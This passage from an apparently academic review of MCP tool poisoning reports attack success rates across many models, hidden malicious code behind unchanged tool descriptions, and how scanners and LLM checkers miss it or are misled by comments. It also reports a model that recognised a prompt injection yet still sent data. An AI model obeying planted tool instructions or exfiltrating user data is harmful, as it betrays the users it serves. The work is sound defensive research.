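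*MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automated the writing of poisoned tool descriptions and tested them on one group of the MCPTox cases. On o1-mini, the success rate rose from 59.5% with the original descriptions to 82.9%. The highest rate was 84.2%, on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the comparison for that model is doubtful because *MCP-ITP* measured 48.2% with the original descriptions, while *MCPTox* reported at most 6.8% for the same type of attack. In the setting that worked best for the attacker, a detector flagged only 0.3% of the new descriptions. The detector looked for malicious text and didn't assign risk classes.

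These early studies suggested that more capable models were more vulnerable because they follow instructions more carefully. In MCPTox, turning on step-by-step reasoning in Qwen3-32B raised the attack success rate from 23.7% to 58.5%. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) reached the same conclusion after the five most capable models in its tests obeyed in over 89% of cases, with GPT-4o close to 100%.

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) studied a browser-based variant of the Model Context Protocol and compared two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with three newer ones, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five of its attacks relied on the wording of a tool's description. Three of these had a lower average success rate against the newer models, and the other two had the same rate against both groups. The largest drop was from 35% to 17%.

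The broadest recent test is by Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*. In July 2026 they ran 18 models against 45 attack scenarios, using 12 frameworks, which are software kits for building agents. The agents' tool calls actually ran, and a test server recorded whatever reached it. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of runs overall, with very large differences between models:

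| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models resisted the attacks far better than its older ones, but Mistral's newer large model did worse than the one before. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only ten runs, but in four of them it identified the text as a prompt injection and still sent the data. Li and Gao had seen similar behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro a year earlier.

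This study counted attacks as successful whether or not they stole data. In 64.9% of the successes, the evidence was a tool call that served the attacker, and in 12.1% a planted secret demonstrably reached the test server. The rest contacted the server without delivering the secret. The share that delivered the secret was low partly because of the test's design, since many of the attacker's tools only logged the call and sent nothing on.

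Better models can't fully explain why the attack success rate was 72.8% in MCPTox but 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 in the other study. Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, and attacks on it succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox but 3.6% of the time in the other study. The two studies used different attacks and defined success differently, so it is safer to compare models within one study than across the two.

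The framework mattered much less than the model. Success rates were between 23.4% and 26.1% for nine of the 12 frameworks, and no framework checked descriptions for planted instructions. Shaikh and Montaruli filed five security reports with four vendors, who rejected all five.

### Suspicious descriptions in public registries

High success rates in tests don't show how common poisoned descriptions are. In June and July 2025, Li and Gao collected 67,057 server listings from six registries. They searched tool descriptions from four of the registries for phrases and labels typical of planted instructions, and checked the matches by hand.

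Li and Gao identified six suspicious cases on the registry mcp.so. Four were proofs of concept, published to show that such an attack is possible. The other two were open to tool confusion, a fault in which two servers offer tools with the same name and the client runs the wrong one. One of these was an email-listing tool whose description included an instruction to call a second tool afterwards, to clear a handled message from the inbox. The instruction looks like a developer's attempt to automate a routine step, but it becomes dangerous if another server offers a tool with the same name as the second one. Li and Gao found that Cursor would then run whichever tool came first in its list.

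The total across the four registries was 18 servers, and most of those were proofs of concept too. But the researchers' program couldn't extract every tool, and they didn't check a sample of the descriptions it passed. Their word search would also have passed `postmark-mcp`, whose email tool had no explanatory text to search.

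## Why reading the description alone cannot settle the risk class

The `postmark-mcp` package turned harmful without any change to its tool descriptions. No description-based classifier could detect a change like that, for the following reasons:

1. The classifier sees a tool's description and nothing else.
2. The tool's author chooses the description and the code separately.
3. An author can therefore give a harmful tool exactly the same description as a harmless one.
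4. Given the same description twice, the classifier has no basis for assigning two different risk classes.

If the two tools deserve different classes, the classifier will be wrong about at least one of them.

### Two tools with one description

Suppose two developers each publish a tool called `count_words`. Both tools have the description "Counts the words in a document", take a file path as their only input, and return the right number. The first tool does nothing else, but the second also uploads the document to a server its developer controls. Any scheme that takes outgoing data into account should put the second tool in a higher class, but nothing in the description shows which tool is which.

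A language model may give different answers on different runs, but that doesn't help. Let p be the probability that the classifier puts this description in the low-risk class. It then misclassifies the harmless tool with probability 1 − p and the harmful one with probability p, so

P(error on harmless tool) + P(error on harmful tool) = (1 − p) + p = 1

A better model or a more careful prompt can change p, but the two error rates will still add up to 1. A cautious classifier with p = 0.1 would rate the harmful tool too low 10% of the time and the harmless one too high 90% of the time.

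King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, built pairs like this from real software. They took 31 third-party MCP servers and altered the source code to imitate a compromised package, producing 82 malicious versions. In 52 of these, the tool list that the server sends to the client was byte-for-byte identical to the original. The hidden changes included silently logging requests and reading credential files during an ordinary call. These 52 cases show that a wide range of attacks need no change to the description, but not how often real attackers leave it alone, because the researchers chose which attacks to build.

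### How far the premises hold

Several research systems, including Ji and colleagues', classify tools from descriptions alone. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) used a language model to label 3,264 benchmark tools as read, write or administer, based on each tool's name and description and some context about the scenario. An independent rater chose the same class for 82% of a sample of 150 tools. In 20 of the 27 disagreements, the rater chose "administer" where the study's label was "write", so the labels tended to err on the low side. The 82% measures how often the two raters agreed, not whether the labels matched the tools' code.

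Few clients base any decision on such a label yet. Yao and colleagues examined 41 open-source clients and agent-building kits, and 32 of them run ordinary tool calls with no approval step by default. In those 32, a harmful tool runs without anyone's consent, whatever its class. Most of the rest ask about nearly every call. Codex CLI and VS Code can skip the prompt based on the tool author's hints, and Qwen Code has a language model decide. The argument from identical descriptions matters most for products that adopt risk classes to ask for approval less often.

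Nothing in current practice forces developers to keep a tool's description consistent with its code. Zhao and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a server that had harmful code inside a tool. They ran it 15 times in each of ten combinations of client and model, and the attack succeeded every time. They attribute this to clients not checking whether a server's behaviour matches its declared function. Attacks using poisoned tool descriptions succeeded 89.3% of the time on average, and failed every time with GPT-4o in Cursor. A model can resist a suspicious instruction that it reads in a description, but harmful code can run without the model seeing any sign of it.

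People will stop using a tool that doesn't do its advertised job, which limits outright falsehood in descriptions but not omissions. If a tool described as a file search only deletes files, users will soon notice, although a single call may be enough to lose something important. A tool with an undisclosed extra effect can keep its users because it still works. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalTool*, added malicious code to 5,727 working tools from public directories. They ran a random sample of 130, and every one still did its advertised job while also carrying out the attack.

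The need to make a tool useful also limits an attacker. An agent will call a tool to send email only if the description makes clear that the tool sends email, and that puts the tool in a high risk class. An attacker who wants a low risk class therefore has to give the tool a harmless job, such as counting words, and have it do harm that can go unnoticed alongside that job.

The input schema also limits some harms. A tool normally can't see the user's request or the agent's earlier steps unless the agent passes them in, as Hu and colleagues point out. The `count_words` tool asks only for a file path, so it wouldn't normally receive the conversation. But a tool that runs on the user's machine inherits the agent's access to files, which may include saved passwords and the agent's stored memory. The schema doesn't show which files the code opens besides the one the agent names. The schema limits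 a remote tool more, because that tool has no direct access to the user's disk, but the server can still keep or pass on whatever the agent sends it.

*No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for reading descriptions. It presents a system that looks for tools vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, using only their names, descriptions and input schemas. In a test on 177 tools from 20 widely used MCP servers, the system identified 94 of the 95 tools that human evaluators confirmed were vulnerable. It can do this because some functions imply a flow of data. A tool that fetches web pages has to pass outside text to the model, however its code is written.

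Zhang and colleagues assume that descriptions are truthful, and they accept that one description fits an effectively unlimited number of programs. They call a vulnerability necessary if every program that fits the evidence has it, and plausible if at least one does. The same distinction applies to risk classes. If a tool advertised as deleting files works as advertised, deletion is a necessary effect. A secret upload is plausible for almost any tool. A description can therefore be good evidence that a tool belongs in at least a certain class, but it can't rule out a higher one.

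Outsiders sometimes have little besides the description to judge a tool by. Zhang and colleagues found that 3,007 of 18,770 servers in the official MCP registry (16.0%) listed a remote address but no package or source repository.

### Honest authors and average accuracy

Most tool developers have no reason to deceive users. An automated checker built by Shi and colleagues found a mismatch in 9.93% of 19,200 tools, and many mismatches don't lower the risk class. Descriptions are therefore good evidence about the average tool. A classifier that reads them can score well on ordinary tools, but that score is almost no evidence of how it would handle a hostile one.

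Suppose a library holds 10,000 tools, of which ten are hostile, and a classifier is right about 95% of the other 9,990. The figures are invented, but they show how little the hostile tools affect the average:

| Classifier's result on hostile tools | Honest tools classified correctly | Hostile tools classified correctly | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses all ten | About 9,490 | 0 | 94.9% |
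| Catches all ten | About 9,490 | 10 | 95.0% |

The first classifier is useless against a hostile author and the second is perfect, but their overall accuracy differs by only a tenth of a percentage point. A developer comparing them by accuracy would see no reason to prefer the second, and might choose the first if it cost less.

Checking a sample by hand is unlikely to expose the difference. Li, Yu and colleagues had a person check 150 tools, as did the privilege study. A random sample of 150 from this library would miss all ten hostile tools about 86% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 would miss them all about 35% of the time.

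Even a sample that included a hostile tool might not show whether a classifier can detect one, because Li, Yu and colleagues' annotators all worked from names and descriptions. If `count_words` secretly uploaded documents, an annotator would probably put it in the lowest class, and a classifier that did the same would be marked correct. To measure performance on hostile tools, researchers need reference labels based on what the tools do, and a separate score for the hostile ones.

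Real collections are much larger than this example. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) gathered 90,200 tools from 10,121 MCP servers. At the example's rate of one hostile tool in a thousand, that collection would contain about 90 hostile tools.

Related systems show the same pattern. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) predicted the risk of an agent's next tool call from the model's internal activity, not from tool descriptions. For GPT-OSS, the predictions were right in 90.3% of 987 cases, but 818 of the correct predictions were for low-risk calls and only 24 were for medium-risk calls, which were much rarer and harder to recognise. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tested scanners on agent skills and found that a scanner with few false alarms could still find only a small share of the malicious skills (very low recall).

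A tool can also end up in too low a class when its author is honest. Yao and colleagues assumed that servers were honest. To find destructive tools quickly in 1,000 repositories, they wrote rules that looked for certain verbs, hints, wording in descriptions and patterns in confirmation code. When they listed every tool in 40 of the repositories, the rules had missed 83% of the destructive ones. This suggests that dangerous tools may not be easy to pick out by their wording, though a careful classifier should do better than these rules, which were only a first filter.

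The same study also estimates how often authors' own hints are too favourable. About 5.4% of the destructive tools that the rules flagged carried a read-only or non-destructive hint and had no confirmation step of their own. The figure rises to at least 10.6% when the destructive tools that the rules missed are included. A client that skipped its prompt whenever it saw either hint would run all of these tools without asking. These figures describe tools from ordinary publishers, who are not known to be trying to mislead the client.

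### Tests of scanners, directories and trained detectors

Researchers have tested several systems that screen tools or servers for signs of malice. These systems don't assign risk classes, so the results are only indirect evidence about description-based classifiers.

In September 2025, Zhao and colleagues reported testing two scanners on 120 malicious servers they had generated, ten for each of 12 attack types. Invariant Labs' mcp-scan, which mainly examines tool descriptions and the flow of information between tools, caught four servers, all with poisoned tool descriptions. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard also uses a language model to inspect source code and configuration files.

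The overall score of four out of 120 is a little unfair to mcp-scan, because many of the attacks were in places it doesn't examine, such as launch settings. The ten servers with harmful code inside a tool are more relevant here. mcp-scan, which reads descriptions, caught none of them, while AI-Infra-Guard caught seven. AI-Infra-Guard had more trouble with misleading text, catching only four of the ten servers with poisoned tool descriptions. Both scanners have had over a year to change, and the generated servers drew on a pool of ten malicious tools, so these rates are best treated as past results, not estimates of current performance.

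In September 2026, King and colleagues found a similar result when they ran Cisco's MCP scanner, using rules that match text patterns, on the tool lists from their altered servers. The scanner raised an alarm in 15.9% of the 731 sessions in which an attack took effect and in 16.3% of 1,140 comparison sessions, so an alarm was no more likely when an attack had taken effect. Some of the alarms in the comparison group may have been justified, because it included some altered servers whose attack never took effect. Still, no text rule could have caught the altered servers whose tool lists hadn't changed, and the rules also missed many of the instructions planted in the tool lists.

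Public directories of MCP servers did no better in an earlier test. Song, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Protocol*, submitted a server with one weather tool to Smithery, MCP.so and Glama. The tool's name and description looked ordinary, but its code called a function that stood in for an attack. All three directories accepted the server without a warning, and Glama labelled it "safe to use".

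The stand-in function did nothing harmful, so a scanner that read the code could reasonably have passed it. However, the project's documentation stated that the server simulated malicious behaviour, and none of the directories acted on that. The test is better evidence of weak screening in mid-2025 than of a description misleading a classifier. A wrong label can still do harm, because 14 of the 20 people the researchers interviewed said that professional-looking listings and security assurances made them more trusting.

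Song and colleagues had also asked those 20 people to choose servers for a travel-planning agent from a mock directory of 13, without mentioning that four were malicious. Participants chose 3.15 servers on average, and 15 of them chose at least one malicious server. That is about as often as would happen by chance, since someone picking three servers at random would include a malicious one 71% of the time. The researchers then revealed that four servers were malicious and asked participants to find them. One person found all four and eight found none, even though most participants relied mainly on reading the source code.

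In *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks*, Mattsson, Nyberg and colleagues (2026) report by far the best scores. They trained three kinds of text classifier to separate malicious tool descriptions from benign ones, and all three classified every description correctly in a test set of 94 benign and 48 malicious ones. If perfect scores also held for harmful tools in general, the argument from identical descriptions would have to be wrong.

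The data contained no tools with harmful code behind a harmless description, so the results don't carry over to them. All the malicious descriptions came from MCPTox, whose poisoned tools carry planted instructions but do no direct harm themselves. The benign descriptions came from well-known developers and popular repositories, and the researchers checked the text of each one for attacks.

Among the words that most influenced one of the trained models, "must", "should" and "will" were associated with malicious descriptions, and words such as "get", "about" and "details" with benign ones. Neither "delete" nor "execute" was among the strongest signs of malice. The model had apparently learned to recognise instructions aimed at an agent, which is useful against poisoned descriptions but has little to do with how dangerous a tool's function is. The description "Counts the words in a document"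 contains no such instructions, whichever version of the code is behind it. Mattsson and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can't find harmful code.

Their study also shows that accuracy can make a poor detector look good, even when malicious examples are common. They ran Cisco's text rules on the same test set as a baseline, and the rules were 69.0% accurate but found only 10 of the 48 malicious descriptions. Labeling every description benign would have been 66.2% accurate.

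### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have directly measured how much an author can lower a tool's risk class by changing its description. A researcher could test this by taking tools with known effects and, without changing their code, writing an honest, an understated and a false description of each. The researcher would then record the risk class a classifier assigned to each description.

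The closest studies each leave out part of this design. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) added a strong label to a harmless tool. The label cut the share of runs in which agents called the tool from 92.8% to 51.7%. Most of the agents that stopped using it did the job through the command line instead, so the share of completed tasks fell only from 98.9% to 96.7%. This is good evidence that text alone can change how agents treat a tool, but the study did not record how risky the agents judged it to be.

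*Toolflation* (2026) compared sellers' claims about their tools with the tools' recorded outputs, which gives an independent measure of honesty. The outcome it measured was again which tool the buyer chose. In 52 of their versions, King and colleagues changed the code and kept the description the same, which is the reverse of the missing experiment.

Only argument and indirect tests therefore support the claim that an author can easily get a harmful tool into a harmless class. For a hidden extra effect, the argument is strong enough that an experiment would add little. If an honest description of `count_words` puts it in a low-risk class, a version that also uploads documents can get the same class by using the same description.

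An experiment would be more informative for tools whose main job is risky, such as deleting records or sending payments. The description of such a tool has to include enough information for an agent to choose it for the right task, and the same information may reveal the risk to the classifier. We don't know how often an author could write a description that meets the agent's needs and still gets a low risk class. That probably depends on how the classifier treats vague wording.

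## Checking descriptions against code

Two tools with the same description can have different code, so a checker that reads the code has evidence that a description-based classifier lacks. *WHYPER* (Pandita, Xiao and colleagues, 2013) made a similar comparison for phone apps, searching Android app descriptions for sentences that explained why an app needed a permission, such as access to the microphone. Across 581 popular apps and three permissions, an average of 82.8% of the sentences the system picked out were correct, and it found 81.5% of those it should have found. However, it did not examine the apps' code, and the researchers state that it doesn't try to detect developers' lies. An app for recording voice notes could eavesdrop on its user and still pass, because its description gives a good reason for using the microphone.

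Gorla, Tavecchia and colleagues (2014) compared apps' descriptions with their code in *Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions*. Their system, CHABADA, sorted 22,521 free Android apps into 32 groups by the topics of their descriptions. It then listed the sensitive phone functions that appeared in each app's code and flagged apps whose lists were unusual for their group. One flagged app, a guide to London restaurants, read the user's account details and phone number and sent them to an advertising service. In a test that included 172 known malicious apps, CHABADA flagged 56% of the malicious apps and 16% of the benign ones. Because the test included far more benign apps, nearly four in five of the flagged apps were benign.

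CHABADA could detect unusual apps but couldn't check whether their descriptions were true. It flagged two poker games because, unlike other apps in their group, they didn't collect personal data. It also relied on Android's permission system, counting a sensitive function only if the app had requested the matching permission. MCP tools don't request permissions, so a checker has to work out their effects from the code. Two research teams published systems for doing this in 2026.

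### Comparing a server with its documentation

Li, Ma and colleagues built a system called MCPDiFF and ran it on 10,240 MCP servers. Their study, from February 2026, describes three stages:

1. A parser reads the source code and records which functions call which others. Starting from each function that nothing else calls, it traces call chains, such as the path from a profile lookup to the database command that the lookup runs.
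2. A language model summarises what each call chain does. It also summarises the features described in the project's README, an introduction for human readers, and its manifest, a file of basic facts about the software.
3. The system turns each summary into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It compares the vectors to see which features of the code also appear in the documentation.

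A server's score falls when its code has features that the documentation leaves out. The researchers sorted the servers into four groups:

| Match | Agreement between documentation and code | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Complete | 5,303 | 51.8% |
| Mostly | 80% to 100% | 3,544 | 34.6% |
| Partial | 40% to 80% | 1,079 | 10.5% |
| Rare | Below 40% | 314 | 3.1% |

The partial and rare groups together contain 1,393 servers (13.6% of the total), but these servers don't necessarily have a tool in too low a risk class. An agent chooses tools from the definitions that the server sends, and it doesn't normally see the README. Some of the "hidden" functions may also be ones that no agent can call, because a function that nothing else calls isn't necessarily a tool. It may be left over from an earlier version or be there for other programmers to use.

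The study's three detailed cases all leave this question open. The code of `mcpx-py`, a framework for building MCP software, has an undocumented function called `killtree` that can shut down any running program and everything that program started. This is dangerous if an agent can use it, but the framework could also need it for internal use. The documentation of `longport-mcp`, which connects to a stockbroking service, omits functions called `submit_order` and `cancel_order`. If the server offers these as tools under those names, the agent and the client can still see that they place and cancel trades. The documentation of `zerops-mcp` describes its GitHub access as read-only, but the code contains an `updateUser` function that changes user information. This case comes closest to a description that lowers a tool's risk class, provided that the function is a tool or that a tool described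 as read-only calls it.

The results by popularity also suggest that the score partly measures how thorough a README is. Of the 105 servers with at least 1,000 GitHub stars, 26 (24.8%) were in the partial or rare groups, compared with 13.6% of servers with fewer than ten stars. Larger projects probably have more functions than their authors would list on an introductory page. The worst mismatches, however, were less common among popular servers, with only two of the 105 in the rare group. Li, Ma and colleagues report no error rate for their system, so it isn't clear how often a human reader would agree with its groupings.

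### Checking one tool at a time

DCIChecker, which Shi and colleagues published in June 2026, compares each tool's own description with the code behind it. Since agents and description-based classifiers read that same description, its results have a closer bearing on approval. Take the version of `count_words` that secretly uploads the document. DCIChecker would handle it in five steps:

1. It scans the server's Python code for four common ways of registering a tool. It collects the tool's name, inputs and explanatory text, and finds the function that runs when an agent calls the tool.
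2. It gathers the code behind that function by following calls to other functions in the same project, up to three layers deep. It leaves out common utility libraries and makes a separate list of sensitive operations, such as network requests. For `count_words`, this list should include the upload, along with the destination if the code contains a fixed address.
3. It gives the description and the gathered code to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asks whether they are consistent.
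4. It gives the model the same material again and asks whether they are inconsistent. Each time, the model has to give its reasons and assign any mismatch to one of the seven subtypes described earlier.
5. If the two answers agree, the label stands. If they differ, even if only on the subtype, the model receives both sets of reasons and makes a final decision.

Steps 3 and 4 may look redundant, but the direction of the question changes the answers a great deal. Shi and colleagues compared the two questions on 400 real tools that they had labelled by hand, of which 197 had a mismatch:

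| Method | Mismatches found (of 197) | Consistent tools wrongly flagged (of 203) |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only whether they are consistent | 93 | 4 |
| Ask only whether they are inconsistent | 197 | 53 |
| Ask both and arbitrate | 192 | 8 |

The model accepted more than half of the mismatched tools when asked whether the description and code were consistent. When asked whether they were inconsistent, it caught every mismatch but also flagged about a quarter of the tools that had none. The two answers differed for 153 of the 400 tools, so arbitration settled more than a third of the labels. If a client asks a model a single question about a tool's safety, the answer may depend just as much on the wording.

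The researchers then ran DCIChecker on 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. Of these tools, 2,170 had no explanatory text, which left 17,030 usable pairs of description and code. DCIChecker reported a mismatch in 1,907 of the pairs, or 11.2%. In total, 775 servers (35.0%) had at least one mismatched tool, but the 183 servers with three or more accounted for 60.3% of all the mismatches.

DCIChecker's 35.0% and MCPDiFF's 13% measure different things. DCIChecker counts a server if even one of its tools is mismatched, and the mismatch can be an advertised feature that doesn't exist. MCPDiFF ignores missing features and puts a server in its two lowest groups only if the agreement is below 80%.

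Carelessness could explain much of both totals. *From Docs to Descriptions* found wrong explanations of tool inputs in 3,449 of 10,831 servers (31.8%) and attributed such faults to a habit of writing the description last, after the code.

### Which mismatches affect risk

About three-quarters of DCIChecker's mismatches concern what the tool is for, and the remaining 24.8% are undeclared side effects. The side effects are the most relevant to approval, because a description can lower a tool's risk class only by leaving out an effect. Their number is roughly

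0.248 × 1,907 ≈ 473 tools

which is 2.8% of the 17,030 usable pairs.

This figure may be too high, because an undeclared effect doesn't always change a tool's class. One tool in the study was described as saving program code to a file, but it also made the file executable. It was a write tool either way. Another was described as returning the text of a document, but it also left a copy of its intermediate results on disk. A client would probably classify it as read-only based on its description, when it should be in the write class.

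The figure may also be too low, because it excludes tools whose main mismatch is functional, such as the "search" tool that deletes files. Adding every functional mismatch except overclaiming would raise the total to about 1,232 tools, or 7.2%. Many of those mismatches wouldn't change the tool's risk class either. For example, one tool advertised weather forecasts but returned exchange rates, and both are lookups from an outside service.

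Some undeclared effects have no obvious place in a risk scheme. An "echo" tool was supposed to repeat the user's message, but its reply also exposed a secret key from the server's settings. All four of MCP's hints could still truthfully have their safest values, because the tool changed nothing and contacted nobody.

A proper count would mean classifying each tool's risk twice, once from its description and once from its code, and counting the tools that the code puts in a higher class. Yao and colleagues came close by comparing destructive tools with their authors' hints, but they didn't classify the descriptions. Until someone does, 2.8% is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

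### Accuracy across the whole collection

The 400 hand-labelled tools came from DCIChecker's own results. Shi and colleagues randomly selected 200 tools that it had called consistent and 200 that it had called inconsistent. Two of the researchers checked every label, and a third settled their disagreements. They found eight false alarms and five misses, which gives

precision = 192 / 200 = 96.0%

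recall = 192 / 197 ≈ 97.5%

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real mismatches that the checker finds.

The researchers also tested five other systems on the 197 real mismatches and on 280 synthetic ones, 40 for each subtype. The table includes the two synthetic subtypes most likely to raise a tool's risk class.

| System | Real mismatches found (of 197) | Synthetic data leaks found (of 40) | Synthetic hidden changes found (of 40) |
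|---|---|---|---|
| DCIChecker | 192 | 40 | 39 |
| MCPDiFF, rebuilt by Shi and colleagues | 90 | 38 | 26 |
| Agent Scan | 50 | 5 | 12 |
| Bandit | 34 | 31 | 8 |
| MCP-Shield | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Semgrep | 5 | 9 | 1 |

Four of these systems serve a different purpose. Agent Scan and MCP-Shield look for security risks in MCP servers, while Bandit and Semgrep look for risky patterns in code. The 31 data leaks that Bandit flagged don't show that it can detect omissions from descriptions, since it would also flag an upload that the tool's author had disclosed. The comparison also leaves out how often each of the other systems flags a sound tool.

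MCPDiFF does better here than its overall score suggests. It found almost as many of the synthetic data leaks as DCIChecker did, and about two-thirds of the hidden changes. Most of its misses were overclaimed features, vague descriptions and heavy resource use, which matter less for approval. MCPDiFF had no public runnable version, so Shi and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description, and the original might perform differently.

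The column of real mismatches favours DCIChecker. It had already flagged 192 of the 197 mismatched tools, so another system could have found at most five more, even if that system was much better at finding the mismatches DCIChecker tends to miss.

The way the sample was drawn also inflates DCIChecker's recall. Half of the sampled tools were ones that it had flagged, but in the whole collection it flagged only 11.2%. The other 15,123 tools passed, and if the sample is representative, 2.5% of them have a mismatch that DCIChecker missed. Scaling each half of the sample up to its real size gives

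missed mismatches ≈ 5/200 × 15,123 ≈ 378

correct detections ≈ 192/200 × 1,907 ≈ 1,831

recall ≈ 1,831 / (1,831 + 378) ≈ 83%

Recall across the collection is therefore closer to 83% than to 97.5%, while precision stays at 96.0%. The true number of mismatches would be about 2,200, or 13.0% of the usable pairs. The recall estimate is imprecise because it is based on five misses, and a 95% confidence interval for the miss rate implies recall of about 68% to 94%.

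This check is still useful for ordinary authors. If undeclared side effects make up the same share of missed mismatches as of detected ones, about 3.2% of all usable pairs have an undeclared side effect, compared with about 0.6% of those that pass the check. The 0.6% could be an overestimate, because DCIChecker missed only one of the 120 synthetic side effects and had the most trouble with vague descriptions, finding 26 of 40.

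Newer models may make fewer mistakes in reading code. Yao and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon read tools' source code to determine whether each tool asked the user for confirmation. The researchers tested the models on 20 tools whose code they had edited so that the right answer was known, four unedited tools, and 30 small servers they had written. Both models were right about all 54. However, the question was narrow and had a definite answer, and the models could search the whole project. The models disagreed more often about which tools were destructive.

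### When the author is hostile

None of these accuracy figures comes from testing the checker against authors who were trying to evade it. The 400 real tools came from public marketplaces. A language model wrote three versions of each synthetic mismatch and an expert chose the best, so the mismatches were probably clear examples of their subtypes rather than well-hidden ones. The 83% recall is therefore weak evidence of how many deliberate deceptions a code check would catch.

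A code check has a clear advantage when the harmful code is visible. Anyone who compared the code of `postmark-mcp` 1.0.16 with its tool description could have spotted the undisclosed blind copy. Cisco has added this comparison to its open-source MCP Scanner, which traces how data moves through a server's code and then has a language model compare the results with the tool's documentation. Cisco says this would have caught a tool that secretly copied users' emails, which is plausible, but its announcement gives no error rates. DCIChecker wouldn't have helped in its current form because it reads only Python, and `postmark-mcp` was a JavaScript package.

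Reading a tool's code makes deception harder, but only in the parts the checker reads. If the two versions of `count_words` have the same visible code, and the upload happens in a part the checker doesn't read, the checker can't tell them apart, just as it couldn't from their identical descriptions.

Some of the code may not exist yet at the time of the check. DCIChecker examines a program without running it, so it misses instructions that the program downloads later. In 2014, Gorla and colleagues listed code generated while an app is running as a limit of their method. Updates cause a similar problem, since a correct check of `postmark-mcp` 1.0.15 would not have helped anyone who then installed 1.0.16. A client can check each new version before running it. It could also give a high risk class to any tool that is visibly able to download and run new code, though this would include some honest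 tools.

DCIChecker can also miss what happens inside outside libraries. Most programs rely on packages written by other people, and DCIChecker records some calls to them without reading their code. Among the calls it found at its three-layer limit, 43.3% went to outside libraries and only 4.7% to more of the project's own functions. Skipping library code is reasonable when authors are honest, because well-known libraries mostly do what their documentation says and reading them all would take a lot of work. But a hostile author could put the harmful code in a library instead of in the project itself.

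*Agent Smith in Action*, the newest large-scale analysis of MCP code, has the same limit. It looks for weaknesses that an outsider could exploit and assumes that the server itself isn't malicious. Analysts tried to reproduce 150 of its reports in an isolated environment and confirmed 124, so about one in six couldn't be confirmed even under that assumption. Nearly a third of its 27,123 reports involved several tools on the same server. For example, one tool may write files while another runs commands but blocks dangerous ones, and together they can allow a command that the second tool alone would have blocked. Each tool could match its own description, so a check of one tool at a time would pass both.

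Even when harmful code is visible, its author can try to mislead a model through comments and function names, which needn't be accurate. *ALIBI* (2026) tested four language-model systems that search code for vulnerabilities, and found that misleading comments could make them miss flaws without changing what the program did. The attacks worked better when the attacker could see the detector's responses and revise the comments. An author who can privately run a public checker has much the same advantage.

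Python tools are especially exposed to this problem because the comment at the top of a function often serves as the tool's description. Unless the checker removes that comment, the model reads the author's claim both as the description and as part of the code it is supposed to test the description against. Removing comments before the model reads the code would be a simple precaution. Function names are harder to do without, because accurate names help the model interpret the code.

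Tool descriptions often can't be checked against code when the server is remote. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) reports that 9,234 of 18,688 servers (49.4%) in a July 2026 snapshot of the official MCP registry listed a remote address. Some of these also have public source code, but a client can't confirm that the operator is running that code or will continue to run it. When source code isn't available, Cisco's scanner relies on its other methods, such as pattern matching, but for a tool like `count_words` there is little for them to analyze beyond the description.

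A code check can still make a hostile author's work harder. It rules out the simplest deception, in which the harmful code sits openly in the project, and it can leave evidence for others to act on. Pandita and colleagues pointed out that a false claim in an app's description can justify removing the app from the store, or even prosecuting its developer. A registry could treat false tool descriptions the same way. It would also help if checkers reported which parts of a tool they hadn't examined, so that clients could treat those parts as a risk, as MCP already does with missing hints. If clients applied that rule strictly, remote servers would get little benefit from a code check. Clients would keep prompting users about those servers' tools unless they had other evidence, such as a record of what the tools do when they run.

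## Checking descriptions against traffic and other observed behaviour

A tester can run a tool in a sandbox and record what it does. This works for any programming language and can expose effects that come from an outside library or from code the program downloads later, which a checker that reads only the project's own code can miss. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tried both approaches on nine deliberately vulnerable MCP servers. Running the servers flagged all nine, while reading their code flagged only two because the code reader couldn't parse JavaScript, the language of the other seven. The test included no safe servers, so it gives no false-alarm rate for either approach.

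### What an observer can record

Suppose an author describes a tool as "Converts a local PDF file to text", but the tool uploads the file to an outside service to do the conversion. Shi and colleagues found a real tool like this by comparing its description with its code. An observer could find the same mismatch without the code by using a monitor to log the tool's system calls, which are the requests a program must make to the operating system whenever it opens a file, starts another program or uses the network.

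| Observation | Expected from a local converter | Would contradict the description |
|---|---|---|
| Files opened | The PDF and the program's own files | Saved passwords or unrelated documents |
| Programs started | Perhaps a helper that reads PDFs | A program that transfers files over the network |
| Network destinations | None | Any outside host |
| Data sent out | None | An amount close to the size of the PDF |
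| Files changed | Perhaps a new text file | A deleted PDF or altered settings |

The amount of data sent helps explain why a tool made a connection. If the converter sends 2 MB while working on a 2 MB file, it has probably uploaded the file. If it sends 500 bytes, it may only be checking for updates, which doesn't fit the description "local" but is much less worrying. A small amount doesn't rule out a leak, because the text of a PDF can be far smaller than the file, and a password is smaller still.

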